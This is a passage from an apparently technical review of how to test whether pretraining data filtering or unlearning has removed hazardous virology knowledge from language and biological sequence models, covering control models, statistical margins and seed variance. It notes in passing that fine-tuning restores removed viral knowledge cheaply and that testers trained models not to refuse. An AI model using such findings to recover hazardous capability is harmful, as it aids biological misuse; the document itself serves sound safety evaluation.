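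To separate the two explanations, one could train a series of models on filtered data with known amounts of the removed text put back, for example 1%, 2% and 5%. If the score climbs steeply with the first small amount, a leak of that size could account for much of the margin. If the score hardly changes, generic inference is the better explanation. A much stricter filter would be less informative because it would remove textbook biology along with any missed documents, and a fall in the score could come from losing either.

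Two checks need no new training. A tester could give the filtered models only the answer options, and if they still scored about 34% on the 868 questions, clues in the options would be enough to explain the margin. The tester could also search the filtered training data for the answer to each question and see whether the models do better on questions whose answers appear there.

### Evo 2, a filtered model without a twin

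Some models train on biological sequences instead of text. They learn to predict the next letter of a genome or a hidden letter of a protein, and researchers use them to estimate how mutations change what a protein does. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of its training data.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval and found a usable signal in Evo 2 despite this filter. One test compares a model's ranking of mutated viral proteins with laboratory measurements. Ranking the mutations by the probability Evo 2 assigns to each sequence gave an average correlation of 0.034, close to zero. A linear probe on Evo 2's activations, trained on 5,600 measured mutations, reached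 0.159, comparable to the score of ESM-2, a protein model whose developers did not filter out these viruses. Another test uses measurements of how severely influenza strains affect mice. A probe trained on 37 strains reached a correlation of 0.46 on the other 332 at the best layer.

Wei and colleagues infer that Evo 2 probably acquired harmful knowledge during pretraining despite the filter, though they describe its overall correlation on mutations as modest. But if the filter worked, Evo 2 is a never-exposed model and its probe scores are the floor. An unfiltered Evo 2 is needed for comparison. If it also scored 0.46, the filter would have made no measurable difference on this test. If it scored 0.8, the filter would have removed a great deal, and 0.46 would be what a probe can extract from general knowledge of genomes.

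The study's other comparison suggests that the floor is high. Wei and colleagues trained the same probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a text model that did not train on genome sequences. Evo 2's correlations were 53% higher on mutations and 77% higher on the influenza strains, so the text model's were about 0.10 and 0.26. A probe on a model with almost no knowledge of genomes can therefore reach more than half of each of Evo 2's correlations. Evo 2's advantage could come from the viruses or from the other organisms in its training data.

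Wei and colleagues then fine-tuned Evo 2 on the kind of viral sequences the filter had removed. The correlation based on the model's own probabilities rose from 0.034 to 0.164. The probe's result on mutations hardly changed, and its result on the influenza strains improved by only 5%. The researchers interpret the probe's small gains as a sign that the model already had the knowledge. But a probe that relied on knowledge of these viruses should have improved more when the model trained on them, and features that have little to do with exposure would produce equally small gains. Fine-tuning is much shorter than pretraining, so it can't replace an unfiltered twin.

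### Filtered and unfiltered protein models at five sizes

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained 23 protein models with the ESM-2 design, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one model on the full collection of about 50 million proteins and the others on filtered versions. The narrowest filter removed the virus families that infect humans, or 0.11% of the proteins. Wider filters removed virus families that infect any eukaryote (0.26%), all viruses (0.88%), and all viruses and their close non-viral relatives (4.8%). At the largest size, they used only the two widest filters.

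The table compares the filtered models with the unfiltered model of the same size. The loss measures how badly a model predicts hidden parts of viral proteins. The last column gives the change in correlation with laboratory measurements of mutations in viral proteins.

| Parameters | Rise in loss, all viruses removed | Further rise, relatives also removed | Change in mutation correlation, all viruses removed |
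|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.0005 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.0007 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.012 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.036 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.086 | −0.124 |

A 0.173 rise in loss means the model gives the correct building block about 16% less probability on average. On non-viral proteins, the loss changed by no more than 0.008 at any size, so the filter had its intended effect and did little damage elsewhere.

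Model size changes both the floor and the effect of exposure. Between the smallest and the largest model, the correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071 for those trained without viruses. The filtered models thus gained 36% as much as the unfiltered ones (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), through general knowledge of proteins. A floor measured on a small model would be too low for a large one. The filter's effect would also look negligible on a small model, because a small unfiltered model learns little about viruses.

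The column for relatives bears on the question that O'Brien and colleagues' filters left open. Close non-viral relatives of viral proteins aren't on the forbidden list, but a model can learn much of the same information from them. Removing the relatives as well raised the largest model's loss by a further 0.086, a third of the total rise. Whether those proteins count as missed documents or as legitimate general knowledge depends on how Maiwald and colleagues define the forget set, and so does the floor.

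The effect also varies greatly between viruses. Among families with at least 20 test sequences, retroviruses account for about 78% of the rise in loss in the largest model trained without viruses. That model's mutation correlation fell by 0.342 on six sets of retrovirus measurements but by only 0.018 on nine sets from the family that includes influenza. A filtered protein model therefore ranks influenza mutations almost as well as an unfiltered one, so a signal about influenza in a filtered model is not evidence that the filter failed. Wei and colleagues used influenza for their test on mice. Their model and task are different, so this result doesn't transfer directly to theirs, but it is a good reason to measure the floor for each virus family.

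A small difference can also mean that the unfiltered model knew little. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering lowered performance more in families where the unfiltered model predicted proteins well, and they note that ESM-2 is weaker on viruses than other protein models are.

They also trained probes on the models' activations to predict which parts of a protein touch when it folds. They used 20 non-viral proteins for training and tested the probes on viral ones, so the probes couldn't learn about viruses from their own training examples. In the largest model, removing all viruses from the model's training data lowered precision on viral proteins by 2.8 percentage points and raised precision on non-viral proteins by 0.6 points.

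Another experiment shows why both twins need the same treatment. Maiwald and colleagues took the largest model trained without viruses and their relatives, and fine-tuned it on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. Its correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its gap of about 0.12 to the unfiltered model. But the same fine-tuning also improves the unfiltered model. When both were fine-tuned, the filtered model was still 0.091 behind, so the gap had shrunk by only about a fifth.

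Fine-tuning on the removed viral proteins restored almost all of the lost performance at every size. The computing cost rose with model size, to at most about $80 for the largest. Maiwald and colleagues estimated in a similar way that one of O'Brien and colleagues' long fine-tuning runs cost about $50. These estimates indicate how quickly a model that lacks the knowledge can learn it, but they don't show whether the filters had left knowledge behind.

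Maiwald and colleagues trained each model once, so they couldn't measure how much two runs with the same data would differ. They also stopped after 150,000 steps, where the original ESM-2 trained for 500,000. At 650 million parameters, the rise in loss from the widest filter was 0.058 after 25,000 steps and 0.147 at the end, and it was still growing. Longer training would probably widen the gap between the twins.

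### A comparison with a different model

When OpenAI assessed its open-weight model gpt-oss, it had no version trained on unfiltered data for comparison. It had reused the filters for hazardous content from an earlier model, GPT-4o, and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that performs about as well on general benchmarks but was trained without the same cut. They trained both models not to refuse requests, then tested them on biology. The results for gpt-oss were "not off trend", and they concluded that cutting the biology data had no substantial effect.

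This is weak evidence about the floor, the score of a model that never trained on the subject, because gpt-oss still trained on about half of the biology data. A fact that appeared in 20 documents would still appear in about ten, and a large model may learn it nearly as well.

The two models may also differ in ways that general benchmarks don't measure. O'Brien and colleagues report that four other open models, of seven or eight billion parameters, scored between 56.5% and 64.6% on the 868 questions, a spread of eight points. The strong filter's whole effect on those questions was 8.5 points, so a comparison between two different models could easily hide an effect of that size.

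## How many control models are needed and what they must share with the tested model

OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini was weak evidence about the floor because the two models may have differed in more than their biology data. An ideal control would match the tested model in everything except exposure to the forget set. Any other difference could make the floor too low, so that a model without the knowledge seems to have kept some, or too high, so that knowledge the model kept goes undetected.

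### What has to match

| How the control differs from the tested model | Likely error in the floor |
|---|---|
| Fewer parameters or training tokens | Too low, because the control can infer less |
| Less science in its remaining data | Too low, because it lacks textbook background |
| It saw forget-set documents that the filter missed | Too high |
| It skipped later training on answering questions | Usually too low |
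| It took an easier form of the test, such as one that shows the options | Too high |
| The tester tried fewer attack settings on it | Too low |

O'Brien and colleagues also kept the share of scientific text about the same. They replaced the documents that their weak filter removed from the annealing stage with flagged documents that the classifier had approved. They split MMLU into two parts, one with 53 subjects far from the filtered material and the other with high-school and college biology. If a control scores as well as the tested model on the 53 subjects but worse on biology, the filter has probably removed textbook background too, and the floor will be too low.

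Leaked documents cause the opposite error. Suppose a clean control would score 35% on a test, the full model 43% and the unlearned model 39%. The unlearned model then scores four points above the control, half of what the forget set added. If leaked documents raise the control's score to 38%, that excess shrinks to one point and the unlearned model looks almost clean.

Testers without a retrained model sometimes use the base model from before fine-tuning instead, although it never saw the retain set either. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) treats the effect of this mismatch as a systematic shift that testers can estimate on other unseen data and correct for.

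The order of later training matters too. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) showed this by fine-tuning Llama and Qwen models on the same four datasets, changing only when the models saw the safety data, which taught them to refuse requests. They then unlearned the safety data from every version in the same way. With gradient ascent on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average log-probability of refusals fell by 14.9 if the safety data had come first and by 2.9 if it had come last. Across their experiments, the loss of accuracy on school mathematics varied by more than 20% with the order.

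Yu and colleagues also prove a version of this for a linear model trained in two stages. If Δ₀ is the difference between the weights of two models that saw the same data in opposite orders, then after t steps of gradient ascent the difference is

Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀

where I is the identity matrix and M depends only on the forget set and the step size. The two models' predictions move apart exponentially, so after enough steps at most one of them can be close to a retrained control. The proof doesn't cover unlearning methods that also use the retain set. Still, a control should go through its later training in the same order as the tested model. Otherwise a gap between them could come from the order and not from exposure.

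Attacks on the tested model and the controls need equal budgets, because taking the best of several attempts raises a score by chance. If equally good settings give scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of 20 attempts will be about 2.8 points above the average. Equal budgets needn't mean identical settings, because a learning rate that suits one model may not suit another. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in comparing unlearning methods on LLaVA. RMU clearly beat KL Min at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ but lost by a wide margin at 5 × 10⁻⁵.

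### Error margins on one set of questions

Even with a perfectly matched control, a small excess may be chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger set. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 30% on O'Brien and colleagues' 868 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If the tested model and the control each answered a separate sample of that size, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 2.2 points and a 95% margin of error of about 4.3 points. That is about half the 8.5-point gap between the unfiltered and strongly filtered models.

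Giving both models the same questions narrows the margin, because some questions are easy or hard for both. If ρ is the correlation between their scores on individual questions, then

SE(difference) = √(SE(tested)² + SE(control)² − 2ρ · SE(tested) · SE(control))

With ρ = 0.5, the margin falls from 4.3 points to 3.0. The answers of models trained on nearly the same data are probably correlated at least that strongly.

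For right-or-wrong answers, the tester can calculate the margin from the questions on which the models disagree. Suppose the tested model scores 33% and the control 30%. The tested model alone is right on 110 questions and the control alone on 84. The excess is 26 questions, or 3.0 points, and its standard error is

√(110 + 84 − 26² / 868) / 868 ≈ 1.6 points

The 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 6.1 points. If the tester ignored the pairing, it would run from −1.4 to 7.4.

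These formulas assume that the questions are independent. On DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for this grouping, three times the 0.44 obtained by assuming independence. WMDP contains near-duplicates, so a tester should group them before calculating a margin. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases. It also cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. A 95% interval that is half as wide as it should be contains the true value about 67% of the time.

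When models write out their answers, each reply also varies by chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that in paired comparisons this noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Asking each question several times reduces the noise from the replies. In one of Miller's examples, asking four times instead of once halves the variance of the score.

### How much training runs vary

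All these margins are calculated for two fixed models, but a control retrained with another random seed would score slightly differently. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained the same baseline three times. Its average over a group of tasks was 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, but its score on a grammar benchmark varied by 1.6 points. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated only the last tenth of a training run, on three separate sets of data. MMLU scores stayed between 36.1% and 36.3%, while scores on a set of easy science questions ranged from 73.8% to 75.1%. Full reruns would probably differ more, because these three shared 90% of their training.

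Other studies found larger differences. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly over eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when only the initial weights changed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between fine-tuning runs was roughly twice the sampling error of 3.4 points on a test of 1,000 questions. But *PolyPythias* (2025), which trained ten seeds at each of five model sizes, found training mostly stable, with some exceptions. No single allowance for this variation suits every test, so testers have to measure it on the test they plan to use.

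One control can't show this variation. With n controls, a tester can rank the tested model among them and compute a p-value from its rank, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does with random networks. If the tested model outscores every control, the p-value is 1/(n + 1), the smallest possible. Reaching 0.05 therefore takes at least 19 controls, and a pool of 30, the size Dorna and colleagues used, can give a p-value as low as 0.032. With 19, a single control scoring above the tested model raises the p-value to 0.10.

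Fewer controls are enough if their scores follow a normal distribution. The tester calculates the controls' mean and standard deviation, s, and sets the threshold at

mean + t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

where t comes from Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. It is large when n is small, because a few scores give a poor estimate of s. The table compares the two approaches, with a false-alarm rate of 5% for the threshold.

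| Controls | Smallest p-value by ranking | Threshold, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | None, because s is unknown |
| 2 | 0.33 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 1.9 |
| 19 | 0.050 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 0.032 | 1.7 |

If the controls' standard deviation s is 1.5 points, the tested model must score 5.1 points above the mean of three controls but only 2.9 above the mean of ten. Most of the benefit comes from the first five to ten controls, which is more realistic to pretrain than a larger number. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026), for example, retrained five models for each setting. However, five scores are too few to show whether the distribution is normal.

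One pool of models can also serve several forget sets. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) trained 256 image classifiers, each on a random half of 50,000 pictures, so about 128 models never saw a given picture. This works for single pictures, but only about one model in a thousand would have seen none of the pictures in a random forget set of ten. For larger forget sets, developers would have to leave out whole blocks of data.

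Someone judging an unlearning method, and not one particular model, has to repeat the original training too. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) argues for many independently trained starting models. With I starting models and J unlearning runs from each, the variance of the average result is

(variance between starting models) / I + (variance between unlearning runs) / (I · J)

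Ten unlearning runs from one starting model shrink only the second term.

### Indistinguishability as a formal standard

Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, define successful unlearning with a game modelled on those that cryptographers use to define secure encryption:

1. An adversary chooses a training set. A challenger trains the original model on it and gives the adversary that model.
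2. The adversary picks a forget set.
3. The challenger unlearns the forget set from the original model, and separately trains a control from scratch without it.
4. The challenger presents the two models in random order.
5. The adversary guesses which one is the control.

The unlearning method passes if, for every adversary with realistic computing power,

P(correct guess) < 1/2 + negl(λ)

Here λ is a security parameter, and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of λ. In the white-box version the adversary can inspect the models' weights, and in the black-box version it can only query the models.

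A nearest-neighbour classifier is a simple model that passes. It stores its training examples and labels a new item by the most similar ones, so deleting the forget set from storage produces exactly the model that training without that set would have produced.

Neural networks did much worse. Brimhall and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on small image classifiers, with 128 trials for each size of forget set. The adversary guessed correctly more than 60% of the time at every size, and every time when the forget set was a whole class of images. One of its strategies was to compare each model's predictions with the original model's, because the unlearned model's predictions were usually closer.

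They also prove that if training is random, as it is for neural networks, no deterministic unlearning method can pass, because the adversary can run the method on the original model and see which candidate matches. Adding noise to a model's answers, a technique from differential privacy, can satisfy the black-box version, but they prove that the original model can then be no more useful than an untrained one. In that scheme, the unlearned model is the original with fresh noise, and it must match the control for any forget set, including all of the training data, which would leave the control untrained.

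This standard is too strict as a test for absent knowledge. An adversary who recognises an unlearned model because it resembles the original, or because the method is deterministic, hasn't shown that the model knows anything about the forget set. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) found that a strict statistical test even distinguished a retrained model from others retrained on the same data with a different batch size or half as many steps. The paper suggests comparing the unlearned model with the whole family of models that someone could have retrained, or testing whether it is closer to the retrained model than to the original.

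### Whether invented facts can replace pretrained knowledge

Pools of 30 controls are practical when developers can make each one by fine-tuning the same base model on invented facts. But Deeb and Roger found that some methods erase such facts more easily than facts from pretraining, and later work supports this finding. Chew and colleagues paired real faces with synthetic identities, and real landmarks with fictitious ones. They fine-tuned two image-and-text models on the invented items, then applied the unlearning method NPO with the same settings to both kinds of knowledge. Performance on the invented items collapsed within the first pass through the data, while knowledge from pretraining declined much more slowly. Some of the difference may come from how often the models had seen each kind of item.

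Their theoretical argument points the same way. Returning to the weights from before fine-tuning removes the invented facts at no cost to anything else the model knew then. Pretrained knowledge has no such earlier state to return to. If γ is how far the score on the target knowledge has to fall, then under their assumptions the loss on other knowledge is at least

μγ² / (2K²) − ε₀γ / K

where μ, K and ε₀ are constants. This is positive only if γ is greater than 2Kε₀/μ, and beyond that point the minimum loss grows faster than the amount of forgetting.

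Rankings of methods may not transfer either. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) found that methods for editing individual facts seemed to do better on pretrained knowledge, while basic unlearning methods did better on fine-tuned knowledge.

Fine-tuned controls give a valid false-positive floor for invented facts, and they can show, with little compute, whether a test detects exposure at all. That floor doesn't apply to a subject such as virology, where a model can infer many answers from the rest of its training. The controls' scores also vary too little for judging a separately pretrained model, because the controls all share one pretraining run and differ only in later training.

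### A procedure for an absence test

The figures below are invented, but close to those for O'Brien and colleagues' 868 questions.

1. **Fix the tests.** Before scoring the tested model, write down the questions, the answer format, the attacks and the number of attempts at each. Also set the largest excess that would still count as absence, here 5 points.
2. **Run every test on the control pool.** Exclude a control only for a reason set in advance, such as poor general ability, and never for its score on the forgotten subject. Here 30 controls average 35.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.
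3. **Set the threshold.** With 30 controls it is 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, or 37.6%.
4. **Confirm that the test detects a full model.** Here the full model scores 43.5% and passes the threshold easily. If it didn't, a low score from the tested model would mean nothing. In one experiment in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026), the scores of original and retrained models barely separated. Sensitivity to partial knowledge matters as well. With the same variation between runs, this test would catch a model that kept half of the full model's advantage about 87% of the time, but one that kept a quarter only about 38% of the time.
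5. **Test the model in question.** Use the same questions, attacks and number of attempts as for the controls.
6. **Report the excess with its interval.** With 30 controls, the 95% interval is the excess plus or minus about 2.1 standard deviations, or 3.1 points. A model that scores 41% has an excess of 6.0 points, with an interval from 2.9 to 9.1, which is good evidence of retained knowledge. A model that scores 36% has an excess of 1.0, with an interval from −2.1 to 4.1. The whole interval is below the 5-point limit, so the tester can report absence to within that limit. If the limit had been 3 points, the result would have been inconclusive.

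Running several tests raises the chance of a false alarm. If three tests split the 0.05 level equally, each needs a p-value of 0.017, which takes 59 controls by ranking. The tester can use fewer controls by giving each model one combined score, its largest excess on any of the three tests, measured in the controls' standard deviations. Ranking the tested model's combined score among the controls' then takes only 19 controls to reach 0.05.
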